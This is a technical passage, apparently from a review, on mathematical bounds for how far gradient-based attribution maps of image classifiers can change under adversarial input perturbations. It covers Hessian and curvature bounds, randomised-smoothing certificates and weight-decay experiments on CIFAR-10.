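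| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.819, −0.215) | (0.819, 0.215) | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.720, −0.023) | (0.720, 0.023) | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.046 |

At $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, the bound is about one and a half times the actual change, which is tight enough to rule out anything close to the 90-degree turn of the ReLU network. At $\beta = 100$, the bound is 6.5, which excludes nothing. The slopes $s(\beta u)$ and $s(\beta v)$ always lie between 0 and 1, so no two gradients of this network can differ by more than 1.41, however far apart the inputs are. For the step from $P$ to $Q$, the bound stops excluding anything once $\beta$ exceeds about 22. At $\beta = 100$, it is still informative for steps up to a length of about 0.04.

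ReLU has no finite $H^*$, because its second derivative is infinite at the kink. The integral still works if we treat the second derivative as a spike with area 1. Each time the path crosses a kink, the spike adds the neuron's weight vector to the gradient or removes it. On the way from $P$ to $Q$, $u$ becomes positive, which adds $w_u$, and $v$ becomes negative, which removes $w_v$. The total change is $w_u - w_v$, which is correct. Dombrowski and colleagues use this method to derive a bound for ReLU networks from their weights.

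The last column of the table is tighter because a step goes in only one direction. The Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue is the most it can stretch a step, whereas the Frobenius norm combines the stretching in all directions. In the example, the two differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. With $d$ input values, the factor can reach $\sqrt{d}$, which is in the hundreds for an ImageNet image.

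Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, use the tighter measure but evaluate the Hessian only at the original input. This makes the bound practical to compute, and the attribution differences stayed within their bounds in more than 10 million attacks. But it relies on the map changing linearly around the input, which they consider a weak assumption for networks trained to be robust.

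The assumption fails in the example at $\beta = 100$. The largest eigenvalue at $P$ is about 4.8, which would limit the change to 0.88, but the actual change is 1.34 because the curvature is stronger further along the path. For ReLU, the Hessian at $P$ is zero, so the same calculation would predict no change.

When an attacker may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the total change to the image can be large even if $\epsilon$ is small. Wang and Kong point out that the bound then grows with the square root of the number of input values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 per value allows an ImageNet image to move by a total length of about 12. A Hessian norm that gives a strong guarantee for a step of length 0.1 may give none for a step that long.

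### The level-set version of 2019

Unlike the path bound, the earlier theorem uses the condition that the attacker has to preserve the output. If the output stays exactly the same, the original and altered inputs lie on the same level set. This is usually a curve when there are two input variables, like a line of equal height on a hillside, and a surface with $d - 1$ dimensions when there are $d$. The gradient points at right angles to the level set, so its direction can only change if the level set bends.

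Dombrowski and colleagues apply this to the normalised gradient $n(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$, which has length 1 and keeps the relative scores of the features. At each point, the bending of the level set has $d - 1$ principal curvatures, one for each of $d - 1$ perpendicular directions within it. A principal curvature is the rate at which $n$ turns as the input moves in that direction. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the one with the largest absolute value anywhere on the relevant part of the level set, and let $d_g(p, q)$ be the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $q$ that stays on it. The theorem is

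$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \; d_g(p, q).$$

The proof connects these curvatures to the Hessian. For a direction $e$ of length 1 within the level set, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

$$\frac{e^\top H e}{\|\nabla g\|}.$$

A limit on the Hessian therefore limits the principal curvatures, as long as the gradient is not too short. The rest of the proof adds up how much $n$ turns along the path, much as the path bound adds up changes in the gradient.

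In the ReLU version of the example, the level set from $P$ to $Q$ consists of three straight pieces with lengths 0.029, 0.141 and 0.029, and it turns by 45 degrees at each of the two kinks between them. Its total length is 0.2, compared with a direct distance of 0.183. Softplus rounds off the kinks. At $\beta = 10$ the largest curvature is about 2.78 and the path is about 0.185 long, so the normalised gradient can change by at most 0.514, and it actually changes by 0.507. At $\beta = 1$ the bound and the actual change are both about 0.063. At $\beta = 100$ the bound is about 3.7, which is again uninformative because two vectors of length 1 cannot differ by more than 2.

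These results are impressively tight, but the theorem needs several assumptions:

- The output must be exactly the same at both inputs.
- The part of the level set near the original input must be in one piece. On a narrow ridge, two nearby points on opposite slopes can have the same height and opposite gradients, while no line of equal height connects them nearby.
- The length of the gradient must stay above some positive number $c$. Where the output is almost flat, even a small Hessian can turn the gradient's direction quickly, because the curvature formula divides by the gradient's length.
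- The network must use softplus, so that the curvature is finite.

Real attacks don't meet the first condition. The 2019 attacks kept the class probabilities only approximately constant, so the theorem did not strictly cover the attacks in the same paper.

The 2020 bound removes this problem because its proof does not depend on the output, so it holds however much the output changes. It also does not require the level set to be in one piece or the gradient to have a minimum length, and it measures distance as the length of the attacker's change. For example, the direct path from $P$ to $Q$ leaves the level set, and the ReLU network's output falls from 0.1 to 0.071 halfway, but this does not affect the bound.

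The drawback of the path bound is that it also allows for input changes that would reveal the attack by changing the output. Take a single softplus neuron, $g(x) = \mathrm{softplus}_{100}(w \cdot x)$, with a weight vector of length 1. Its Hessian norm reaches 25, so the path bound allows the gradient to change by up to 2.5 over a step of 0.1. But the output depends only on $w \cdot x$, so any two inputs with the same output have the same gradient. The level sets are flat, and the 2019 theorem correctly gives a limit of zero.

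### High curvature does not prove that an attack exists

Low curvature guarantees that the gradient map is stable. If the Hessian norm is at most 0.5 everywhere within a distance of 0.1 of the input, no attack within that distance, known or unknown, can change the map by more than 0.05. Higher curvature raises this limit but does not prove that any attack can reach it.

In the single neuron, for example, all the curvature lies in the direction that changes the output, so an attacker who must keep the output constant cannot use it. Even if the attacker could change the output slightly, that would change only the size of the scores, not their pattern.

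Curvature can also be high over too short a distance to change the map much. At $x_2 = 0$, the function $g(x) = x_1 + 0.01\,\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_2)$ with $\beta = 10{,}000$ has a Hessian norm of 25, and its level set has the same curvature. But the first entry of the gradient is always 1 and the second stays between 0 and 0.01, so no change to the input can change the map by more than 0.01. Along other paths, the gradient may turn one way and then back again, so the map ends up changing much less than the bound allows.

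Wang and Kong show that a step along the Hessian's strongest direction moves the map exactly as far as their limit allows, if the map is linear near the input and the attacker need not preserve the label. They also derive a tighter bound that takes the label into account, for maps whose scores add up to the output. Many directions in an image barely affect the output, and some of these may well have high curvature. Successful attacks on real networks suggest that this is common, but showing it for a particular network and image still requires finding the altered input.

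### Which maps the proof covers

The path bound applies to the gradient map of any sufficiently smooth score. It depends on the Hessian of that same score, so limiting the Hessian of the training loss, for instance, does not by itself limit how far the gradient map of the class score can move.

Taking absolute values of the scores cannot increase the distance between two maps, so the bound still holds afterwards. But it can hide a change completely. In the ReLU example, a heatmap of absolute scores would show (0.707, 0.707) at both $P$ and $Q$, even though the second feature's score had changed sign.

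If all the scores in a map are tiny, a tiny change can alter the whole pattern, and rescaling the map makes this visible. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue by the length of the gradient. They call the result normalised curvature and prove that limiting it also limits how much the gradient can change relative to its original length. Multiplying the network's output by 0.1 makes the Hessian ten times smaller but doesn't change the normalised curvature or the rescaled map.

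In their tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, penalising the length of the gradient lowered the average Hessian norm by a factor of about 8, but the normalised curvature by a factor of only 3. Much of the apparent gain in smoothness came from shorter gradients, so a drop in the Hessian norm can overstate how much harder the pattern of a map has become to change.

For other methods based on gradients, the proof needs an extra term. Gradient times input changes when the input changes, even if the gradient stays fixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out the corresponding bound on integrated gradients for a model with a single neuron, $g(x) = \varphi(w \cdot x)$:

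$$\|\Delta h\| \le \Big( \max|\varphi'|\, \|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \max|\varphi''|\, \|w\|^2\, \|x - \bar x\| \Big)\, \|\delta\|.$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the change in the map and $\bar{x}$ is the baseline. The first term depends on slope, because a feature that moves further from its baseline value should get a different score. The second depends on curvature and grows with the distance to the baseline. The factor of one half arises because integrated gradients averages over the line from the baseline to the input, and the points on that line move by half of $\delta$ on average. The same argument works for deep networks if both the slope and the Hessian are bounded in the region between the baseline and the two inputs. Reducing curvature then lowers the limit but cannot bring it to zero.

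The path bound applies to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an input, because it holds for each of those maps. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for SmoothGrad that doesn't involve the Hessian. If the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the change in the averaged map is at most $2F/\sigma^2$ times the length of the change in the input. This second bound holds even for ReLU networks, but only for the exact average over infinitely many copies.

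A limit on the Hessian alone cannot bound how far an LRP map moves. Let $g(x) = x_1 + x_2$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The function is linear, so its Hessian is zero everywhere. LRP divides a total relevance of 1 in proportion to each pixel's contribution to the output, so the input (0.01, 0.01) has the map (0.5, 0.5). A step of about 0.007 to (0.015, 0.005) keeps the output at 0.02 but changes the map to (0.75, 0.25). This change is legitimate because the pixels' contributions have shifted, yet the path bound would be zero.

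In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues expected comparable results for LRP and similar methods, but left extending their theory to these methods for future work. The 2020 paper again relies on experiments for LRP and guided backpropagation.

Attention maps also fall outside the proof. A transformer's attention weights determine how much each patch of an image draws on the others, and some maps display these weights directly. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that the curvature of the output does not govern how far such a map can move. In the usual design, the weights for each patch add up to 1, and the map's movement depends on how strongly an attacker can concentrate them on a few patches. The map can hardly change if the weights must stay almost even, but it can change much more if the layer can put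 nearly all the weight on one patch. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that training methods which stabilise gradient maps often fail to stabilise attention maps.

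## Bounds from weights and activations, and how tight they are

The path bound requires a value for $H^*$, the largest Hessian norm, but nobody can measure the Hessian at every possible input. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues bounded the curvature of the level sets by $\beta C$, where $C$ depends on the weights in a way they did not specify. Their 2020 paper instead gives an explicit bound on the Hessian norm. This bound depends only on the weights and two properties of the activation function, so anyone with the network can calculate it quickly.

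### A limit on the Hessian

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper covers fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the layer below. Let $N_l$ be the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix in layer $l$, let $L$ be the number of layers, and let $P = N_1 N_2 \cdots N_L$ be the product of all the norms. Let $\Sigma_1$ be the steepest slope of the activation function and $\Sigma_2$ its largest second derivative, both in absolute value. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

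$$\|H\|_F \le \Sigma_2\, P \sum_{m=1}^{L} \Sigma_1^{L+m-2}\, N_1 N_2 \cdots N_m .$$

The sum has one term for each layer $m$, which limits the curvature that arises in that layer. The proof applies the chain rule twice. In matrix form, it goes as follows:

1. Let $J_m$ be the matrix of derivatives of layer $m$'s incoming sums with respect to the input. By the chain rule, it is the product of the weight matrices of layers 1 to $m$, with the slopes of $m-1$ layers of activation functions in between. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so $\|J_m\|_F \le \Sigma_1^{m-1} N_1 \cdots N_m$.
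2. Let $v_m$ be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations of layer $m$. The same argument for the layers above gives $\|v_m\| \le \Sigma_1^{L-m} N_{m+1} \cdots N_L$.
3. The gradient is a product that contains the slopes of every layer. These slopes change as the input moves, and the product rule turns this into one term per layer: $H = \sum_m J_m^\top D_m J_m$. Here $D_m$ is a diagonal matrix. Its entry for each neuron is the neuron's entry in $v_m$ times the second derivative of its activation function, so its norm is at most $\Sigma_2 \|v_m\|$.
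4. Multiplying these limits gives the formula. The norms up to layer $m$ count twice, once within $P$ and once separately, because $J_m$ occurs twice.

The formula suggests that attribution maps can be made more stable by shrinking the weights, as weight decay does, or by choosing a smoother activation function. In a six-layer network, the largest term typically contains twelve norms, so shrinking every norm by 10% lowers that term by 72%. For softplus, $\Sigma_1 = 1$ and $\Sigma_2 = \beta/4$, so halving $\beta$ halves the bound.

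A smaller $\beta$ helps only if the weights don't grow to compensate. Dombrowski and colleagues show that a softplus network with $\beta = 10$ computes the same function as one with $\beta = 1$ whose first-layer weights are ten times as large and whose last-layer weights are a tenth as large, with the biases adjusted to match. If the last layer has no activation function, the formula gives the same limit for both networks, as it should, because their Hessians are identical.

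In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the first weight matrix has rows $w_u$ and $w_v$, so its norm is $\sqrt{2}$. The second layer adds the two neurons with weights of 1, so its norm is also $\sqrt{2}$. Because the second layer has no activation function, it adds no curvature, and the formula reduces to one term, $2 \times \sqrt{2} \times \beta/4 \approx 0.707\beta$. This bound is twice the true maximum of $0.354\beta$.

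### Counting kinks in ReLU networks

As $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, $\Sigma_2 = \beta/4$ grows without limit, and Theorem 1 stops limiting anything. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for ReLU networks, Theorem 2, by treating the second derivative as a spike at each kink. If the path crosses $n$ kinks, the theorem says that

$$\|\nabla g(x+\delta) - \nabla g(x)\|^2 \le n P^2 .$$

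Here $P$ is again the product of all the weight norms. The theorem assumes that the output stays constant along the path, but the proof never uses this assumption. $P$ shrinks with the weights, so the paper concludes that weight decay "certifiably improves robustness" for ReLU networks too.

The paper does not check how informative this limit is, although doing so takes only a few lines of algebra. The same algebra reveals a mistake in the last step of the proof. Each crossing changes the gradient by a vector of length at most $P$. By the triangle inequality, the sum of $n$ such vectors has length at most $nP$, so the squared change is at most $n^2P^2$. The proof instead adds the squared lengths and gets $nP^2$, which is not valid in general. For example, two identical vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, whose squared length is 4, not 2.

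The limit in Theorem 2 is also weak. ReLU's slope is never above 1, so by the chain rule the gradient's length is at most $P$ at every input, and two gradients can never differ by more than $2P$. Theorem 2 limits the change to $\sqrt{n}\,P$, which is no improvement on $2P$ once the path crosses four kinks. With the corrected limit of $nP$, this happens at two kinks. The network that Dombrowski and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has almost 100,000 neurons with activation functions, so even a short path may cross many kinks.

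The change cannot exceed $P$. Each entry of the gradient is a sum over all routes through the network from that input feature to the output. A route contributes the product of its weights if all the neurons along it are active, and nothing otherwise. Switching neurons on or off therefore changes a route's contribution by at most the absolute value of that product. Adding up these absolute values for each feature gives a vector whose length is at most $P$, because replacing weights by their absolute values leaves the norms unchanged.

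This makes the inequality in Theorem 2 hold, because $\sqrt{n}\,P$ is at least $P$ whenever the path crosses a kink. But it also makes the count of kinks unnecessary, leaving only the limit $P$. Weight decay lowers $P$, but $P$ is the same for an invisible change to a photograph as for a completely different photograph, so lowering it doesn't address what makes manipulation a problem.

### The formula against measured curvature

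For each network they trained, Dombrowski and colleagues list the average norm of the weights and the average Hessian norm on images. This makes it possible to test Theorem 1, which the paper does not do. With $\beta = 10$ and moderate weight decay ($\lambda = 0.0005$), the average weight norm is 11.24 and the average Hessian norm is 91.68. The network has six layers with weights. If each had the average norm, the largest term in the formula would be

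$$11.24^{12} \times \frac{10}{4} \approx 10^{13}.$$

This network's output layer has no activation function, so its term is zero. The largest remaining term is $11.24^{11} \times 2.5$, or about $9 \times 10^{11}$, which is still about ten billion times the measured average.

The comparison relies on several approximations:

- The layers don't all have the same norm. According to the paper, the norms within a network tend to differ by less than a factor of ten. Unequal norms with the same average could lower the result by a factor of a few thousand at most.
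- The theorem is about fully connected networks, and four of the six layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image. Written as a fully connected layer, it has a matrix with one copy of the filter for each position. With 32 × 32 positions, the norm of this matrix can be up to 32 times that of the filter. If the published norms are those of the filters, the correct bound is far higher still.
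- The measured value is an average over images, while the theorem limits the maximum over all possible inputs. The maximum is unknown and must be higher than the average, so part of the gap may not be the formula's fault.

The bound is still unusable. With the same average norm, $P$ is about 2 million, and it also limits the change in the gradient for softplus. Theorem 1 gives a lower limit than $P$ only if the change to the image is shorter than about 0.000002. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255 in one colour value, which is almost 2,000 times that length.

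The formula also exaggerates the effect of smaller weights. Without weight decay, the same network had an average weight norm of 30.01 and an average Hessian norm of 503.61. Reducing the weight norm to 11.24 lowers the largest term by a factor of about 49,000, but the measured Hessian norm fell by a factor of only 5.5. The theorem gives the correct direction of the effect, and it gave Dombrowski and colleagues a good reason to try weight decay and softplus, but it can't be used to estimate how much either of them helps.

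Much of the excess comes from multiplying norms layer by layer. As with the Hessian, the Frobenius norm overstates how far a layer can stretch a single vector. A layer that copies 256 values unchanged stretches nothing, but its Frobenius norm is 16. The proof also assumes that each layer's output points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and that every neuron has the steepest possible slope. These errors multiply across layers, so a factor of two in the tiny network can become a factor of billions in a network with six layers.

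### Limits for one network and one image

A bound that covers every input has to allow for the worst one. Wang and Kong (2023) instead calculate a bound for a particular trained network and image, using only the curvature at that image. The table gives their results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks on both its predictions and its attribution maps, for image changes of length 0.1. The angle is between the maps before and after the change.

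| Map | Average measured change | Average limit | Average measured angle | Average limit on angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.09 | 0.31 | 6.9° | 7.4° |
| Gradient times input | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.5° | 2.6° |
| Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.8° | 3.8° |

These limits are a few times higher than the measured changes, rather than ten billion times higher. They also rule out any visible change in the map's overall pattern, since a turn of 7 degrees is small. But an image change of length 0.1 is tiny too. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it moves each one by less than half a unit on the scale from 0 to 255.

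Wang and Kong also calculated limits for attackers who may change every value by up to 0.1, or about 25 units, which a person could see. For six robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10, the limits were between 35 and 45 degrees, and the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues turned the integrated-gradients maps by 22 to 31 degrees on average. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one network's limit was 64 degrees for changes of only 0.05, but the measured average was 13 degrees.

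Because of the linearity assumption, the bounds are estimates, not guarantees, and some attacks exceeded them. For changes of limited length, up to 0.4% of the attacked maps on CIFAR-10 lay outside the basic bound, and up to 6.2% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The claim that all 10 million attacks stayed within the bounds depends on a correction, in which Wang and Kong take a step in the direction that should move the map most, measure how far the map moves, and raise the bound if necessary. This checks only one direction, so the map could still move further in another. The tests used a standard attack on predictions, which does not search for the largest change in the map.

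The calculation requires the derivative of every score in the map with respect to every input value. This matrix has about 9 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and would have about 23 billion for an ImageNet image. The 2023 paper nevertheless describes the method as scalable to larger images. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) calls the method's assumptions strict and its computation intractable for larger images on modern networks.

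ReLU networks allow a guarantee without such an assumption, because their gradient is constant within each linear region. A change smaller than the distance from an image to the nearest boundary of its region cannot alter the gradient map. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola calculated such distances in 2019. For the neuron ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$ at the input (1.01, 1), the distance is about 0.007. In a network with thousands of neurons, the nearest boundary is likely to be very close, and the method does not limit how much the gradient can change beyond it.

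### Guarantees from averaging

Randomised smoothing averages a network's results over many noisy copies of the input and needs no derivatives of the map. The noisy copies of two similar images largely overlap, so the averages must be similar too, however erratic the network is. Researchers first used smoothing to protect predictions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight guarantee for Gaussian noise, which holds for any network architecture.

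*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) extended the argument to attribution maps. Let $\bar{h}_i(x)$ be pixel $i$'s score, averaged over copies of the image $x$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose the score is always between 0 and 1. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If an attacker changes the image by a length of at most $\rho$, then $\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}_i)$ changes by at most $\rho/\sigma$.

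Suppose one pixel is among the top-ranked pixels in 90% of the noisy copies and another in 60%, and the attacker's change has length $0.25\sigma$. The change can shift $\Phi^{-1}$ of each share by at most 0.25. At worst, the first pixel's value falls from $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ to 1.03, a share of 85%, and the second's rises from $\Phi^{-1}(0.6) = 0.25$ to 0.50, a share of 69%. The attacker therefore cannot reverse their order.

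Levine and colleagues use such comparisons to derive a guarantee for the top $K$ pixels. To certify that at least 800 of the top 1,000 will stay there, it is enough to show that the pixel ranked 800th is so far ahead of the one ranked 1,200th that the attacker can't reverse their order. For the overlap to fall below 800, at least 201 outsiders would have to enter the top 1,000, and at least one of the original top 800 would have to drop out. Only 199 outsiders rank above 1,200th, so a pixel ranked 1,200th or lower would have to overtake one of the original top 800.

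The method failed for ordinary SmoothGrad. With the usual 50 noisy copies, uncertainty in the averages alone requires two scores to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues increased the number of copies to 8,192, which reduced the uncertainty on each score from 0.395 to 0.031, but the guarantees were still poor. They therefore set the highest scores in each copy's map, for example the top 10%, to 1 and the others to 0 before averaging. The resulting Sparsified SmoothGrad map shows how often each pixel ranks near the top. This change gave useful guarantees on ImageNet, which hold for each image with a probability of at least 95%.

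The protection covers only very small changes. The ImageNet results are for changes of length $\rho = 0.03$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This allows an attacker to change a single colour value by about 8 units out of 255, or to change 58 of the image's 150,528 values by one unit each. According to Cohen and colleagues, a length of 1.0 would allow an attacker to change 1,000 values by 8 units each. Levine and colleagues write that their guarantee appears loose for the much larger changes in their attack experiments. The method requires 8,192 gradient computations per image, compared with one for an ordinary gradient map, and the guarantee applies only to the averaged map, not to the ordinary one.

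*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels instead of the overlap between two sets. It treats an attribution map as a segmentation, in which every pixel gets a label, and computes how far the image can change without changing a pixel's most common label across noisy copies. With two labels, "important" and "unimportant", if a pixel gets the more common one in a share $p$ of the copies, that label stays the most common for all image changes shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This length is $1.28\sigma$ for $p = 0.9$, but only $0.13\sigma$ for $p = 0.55$. A larger $\sigma$ increases the length at a given $p$, but it also makes the network's results on the noisy copies less consistent, which lowers $p$.

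Pixel-level certification is easier to use than a single number for the whole image, because a doctor could see which parts of a heatmap are safe. The paper presents its method as the first of this kind, although Levine and colleagues had already bounded how far a single value can fall in the ranking.

Wang and Kong's 2024 method averages over points drawn evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. They want to limit the angle between the averaged maps $h$ of the original and altered images, and claim that its cosine is at least

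$$T = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + A^2}}, \qquad A = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}.$$

Here $M$ is the greatest possible length of the map before averaging, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in only one of the two balls. $h$ can change by at most $A$, because the two averages differ only because of the points that the balls don't share.

However, the formula for $T$ is wrong. It gives the angle for a change at right angles to $h$, but a change that also shortens $h$ can turn it further. One counterexample is the single-input network $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose gradient is 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$. Smoothing with $r = 1$ gives an averaged gradient of −0.25 at $x = -0.25$ and 0.25 at $x = 0.25$. The output is the same at both inputs, but the maps point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. With $\|h\| = 0.25$, $M = 1$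 and $V_U/V_S = 0.5$, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45 for this cosine.

In the correct version, given in the 2023 paper, the cosine is at least $\sqrt{1 - A^2/\|h\|^2}$ if $A$ is smaller than $\|h\|$, and otherwise there is no guarantee. Any $T$ below 0.71 means that $A$ is larger than $\|h\|$. The highest $T$ values that Wang and Kong report in 2024 are 0.64 for MNIST and 0.30 for ImageNet, so the correct formula gives no guarantee for any of these results. On ImageNet, even their most favourable setting compares averages over balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart. In 150,528 dimensions, such balls share practically none of their volume, so the two averages are taken over almost entirely different points.

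In Wang and Kong's tests on MNIST, none of the 200,000 attacked images per setting fell below the claimed limit. This suggests that the averaged maps of those networks are fairly stable, but it proves nothing about attacks they didn't try. The calculation normally uses 100,000 samples, and they report that it takes about 15 seconds per image for ImageNet.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) provides a different kind of guarantee, against attackers who want to change the prediction while keeping the explanation looking harmless. It applies only to classifiers that make a prediction from each of many random groups of features and then take a vote. Suppose an attacker may modify up to $T$ features, such as words in a text. A group's vote can change only if the group contains a modified feature, so the attacker can't change the result unless the modified features influence enough votes. From this, the paper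 derives a minimum number of modified features that must appear among the top-ranked features of the explanation, which helps a user find the tampering after a wrong prediction. The guarantee doesn't limit how much the explanation can change when the prediction stays the same.

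## Weight decay

Dombrowski and colleagues tried weight decay because, by Theorem 1, smaller weights lower the bound on the Hessian. Researchers have known since around 1990 that weight decay can help a network classify new examples correctly, but nobody had established how it affects attribution maps.

Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight $w_i$ in the direction that lowers the training loss $\mathcal{L}_0$. Weight decay also shrinks the weight slightly at every step:

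$$w_i^{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\, w_i - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_0}{\partial w_i}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \alpha\lambda$ and then applies the usual gradient update for the loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, for example, a weight that has no effect on the loss shrinks by 0.05% per step and halves in about 1,400 steps. A weight that does affect the loss settles where the shrinking and the gradient update cancel out.

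### One small network in 145 versions

All the networks in the 2020 paper have the same architecture. Four convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters are followed by a fully connected layer of 256 neurons and an output layer with one score for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The first two convolutional layers have 32 channels and the other two have 64, with max-pooling after each pair. The network has about 1.1 million parameters, 94% of them in the 256-neuron layer.

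Dombrowski and colleagues trained this network in 145 configurations. Five use ReLU and differ only in $\lambda$. The other 140 use softplus and combine different values of $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the strength of the Hessian penalty. They trained for at most 200 passes through the training images and aimed to bring all the networks to a similar accuracy.

The test is the same for every network:

1. Compute the gradient map of a test image, then combine the colour channels and rescale the scores in the usual way.
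2. Add Gaussian noise to the image and compute the map of the noisy image in the same way.
3. Calculate the PCC between the two maps, and average it over all 10,000 test images.

Dombrowski and colleagues used noise levels of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 because noise in this range lowers accuracy only slightly but changes the maps a lot. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.025 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a length of about 1.4, 14 times the length in Wang and Kong's table of limits above.

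Two features of the design make these results less precise than they look. The average covers the whole test set, including any images whose predicted class changed, and the maps for those images should change too. Each configuration was also trained only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with different random starting weights. At least one run went badly wrong, since a softplus network with $\lambda = 0.01$ and a very weak Hessian penalty reached only 64% accuracy, while comparable networks with no penalty or a slightly stronger one reached about 80%. Small differences between configurations may therefore be due to chance.

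### Results for ReLU networks

The table shows the five ReLU networks. The last column is the average Frobenius norm of a layer's weights.

| λ | Accuracy | PCC, ν = 0.005 | PCC, ν = 0.01 | PCC, ν = 0.025 | Average weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.75% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 30.79 |
| 0.00005 | 86.38% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 23.28 |
| 0.0005 | 88.63% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 11.37 |
| 0.005 | 86.10% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 4.80 |
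| 0.01 | 81.41% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 3.61 |

At the highest noise level, weight decay with $\lambda = 0.005$ roughly doubles the PCC, from 0.32 to 0.64. The square of the PCC is the share of the variation in one map that a linear rule could predict from the other. By this measure, the original map predicts about 10% of the variation in the noisy image's map without weight decay and 38% with it. This is a clear improvement, but a user comparing the two heatmaps would still see many differences.

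Up to $\lambda = 0.0005$, accuracy rises along with the PCC. At $\lambda = 0.005$, accuracy is still slightly higher than without weight decay, so Dombrowski and colleagues count this setting among those that make maps more robust at comparable accuracy. But few people would choose $\lambda = 0$ in practice. Someone who tuned $\lambda$ for accuracy alone would pick 0.0005 and get a PCC of 0.45. Going from there to 0.005 raises the PCC to 0.62 but lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which is about 250 more errors in 10,000 images. Doubling $\lambda$ to 0.01 lowers accuracy by another 4.7 points and barely increases the PCC.

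SSIM also rises with $\lambda$ and MSE falls, so the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of measure. The improvement also appears with Laplace noise, which produces large deviations more often than Gaussian noise does, and with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few randomly chosen pixels black or white.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP also become more stable. LRP has the least room to improve, because its PCC is already 0.91 without any of the three training choices. Its improvement is notable because Theorem 1 does not cover LRP maps.

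### Smaller weights alone do not stabilise the pattern

In ReLU networks, shrinking the weights can lower the bound without making the pattern of the map any more stable. For these networks, the table therefore does not confirm the theory's explanation that smaller weights make the maps more stable by lowering the bound.

ReLU has the property that $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $c$. Suppose we multiply all the weights of a network with $L$ layers by $c$. In the first layer, we also multiply the biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums) by $c$, in the second layer by $c^2$, and so on. Every activation in layer $l$ is then $c^l$ times its old value, and max-pooling doesn't interfere, because the largest of four values stays the largest. For the output and the gradient map, this means that

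$$g_{\text{new}}(x) = c^L g(x), \qquad \nabla g_{\text{new}}(x) = c^L\, \nabla g(x).$$

The factor $c^L$ is the same for every image and every pixel, so it cancels when we rescale the map to a sum of 1. Even without rescaling, it wouldn't change the PCC. The kinks also stay where they were, so noise changes the pattern of the map exactly as much as before.

In the two-neuron example with ReLU, halving the weights in both layers divides the gradient by four. The map at $P$ becomes (0.177, −0.177) and the map at $Q$ becomes (0.177, 0.177). The distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.35 and the bound falls by the same factor, but the angle between them is still 90 degrees.

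In the CIFAR-10 network, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.005 lowered the average weight norm from 30.79 to 4.80. If all six layers had shrunk in proportion, the product of the norms and the bound of Theorem 2 would both have fallen by a factor of about 70,000, and the PCC would have stayed at 0.32. The PCC instead rose to 0.62, so training with weight decay must have changed something other than the scale of the weights.

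The accuracy is independent evidence that weight decay did more than shrink the class scores proportionally. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so it can't change any prediction. But accuracy rose by almost 3 points at $\lambda = 0.0005$ and fell by more than 4 at $\lambda = 0.01$.

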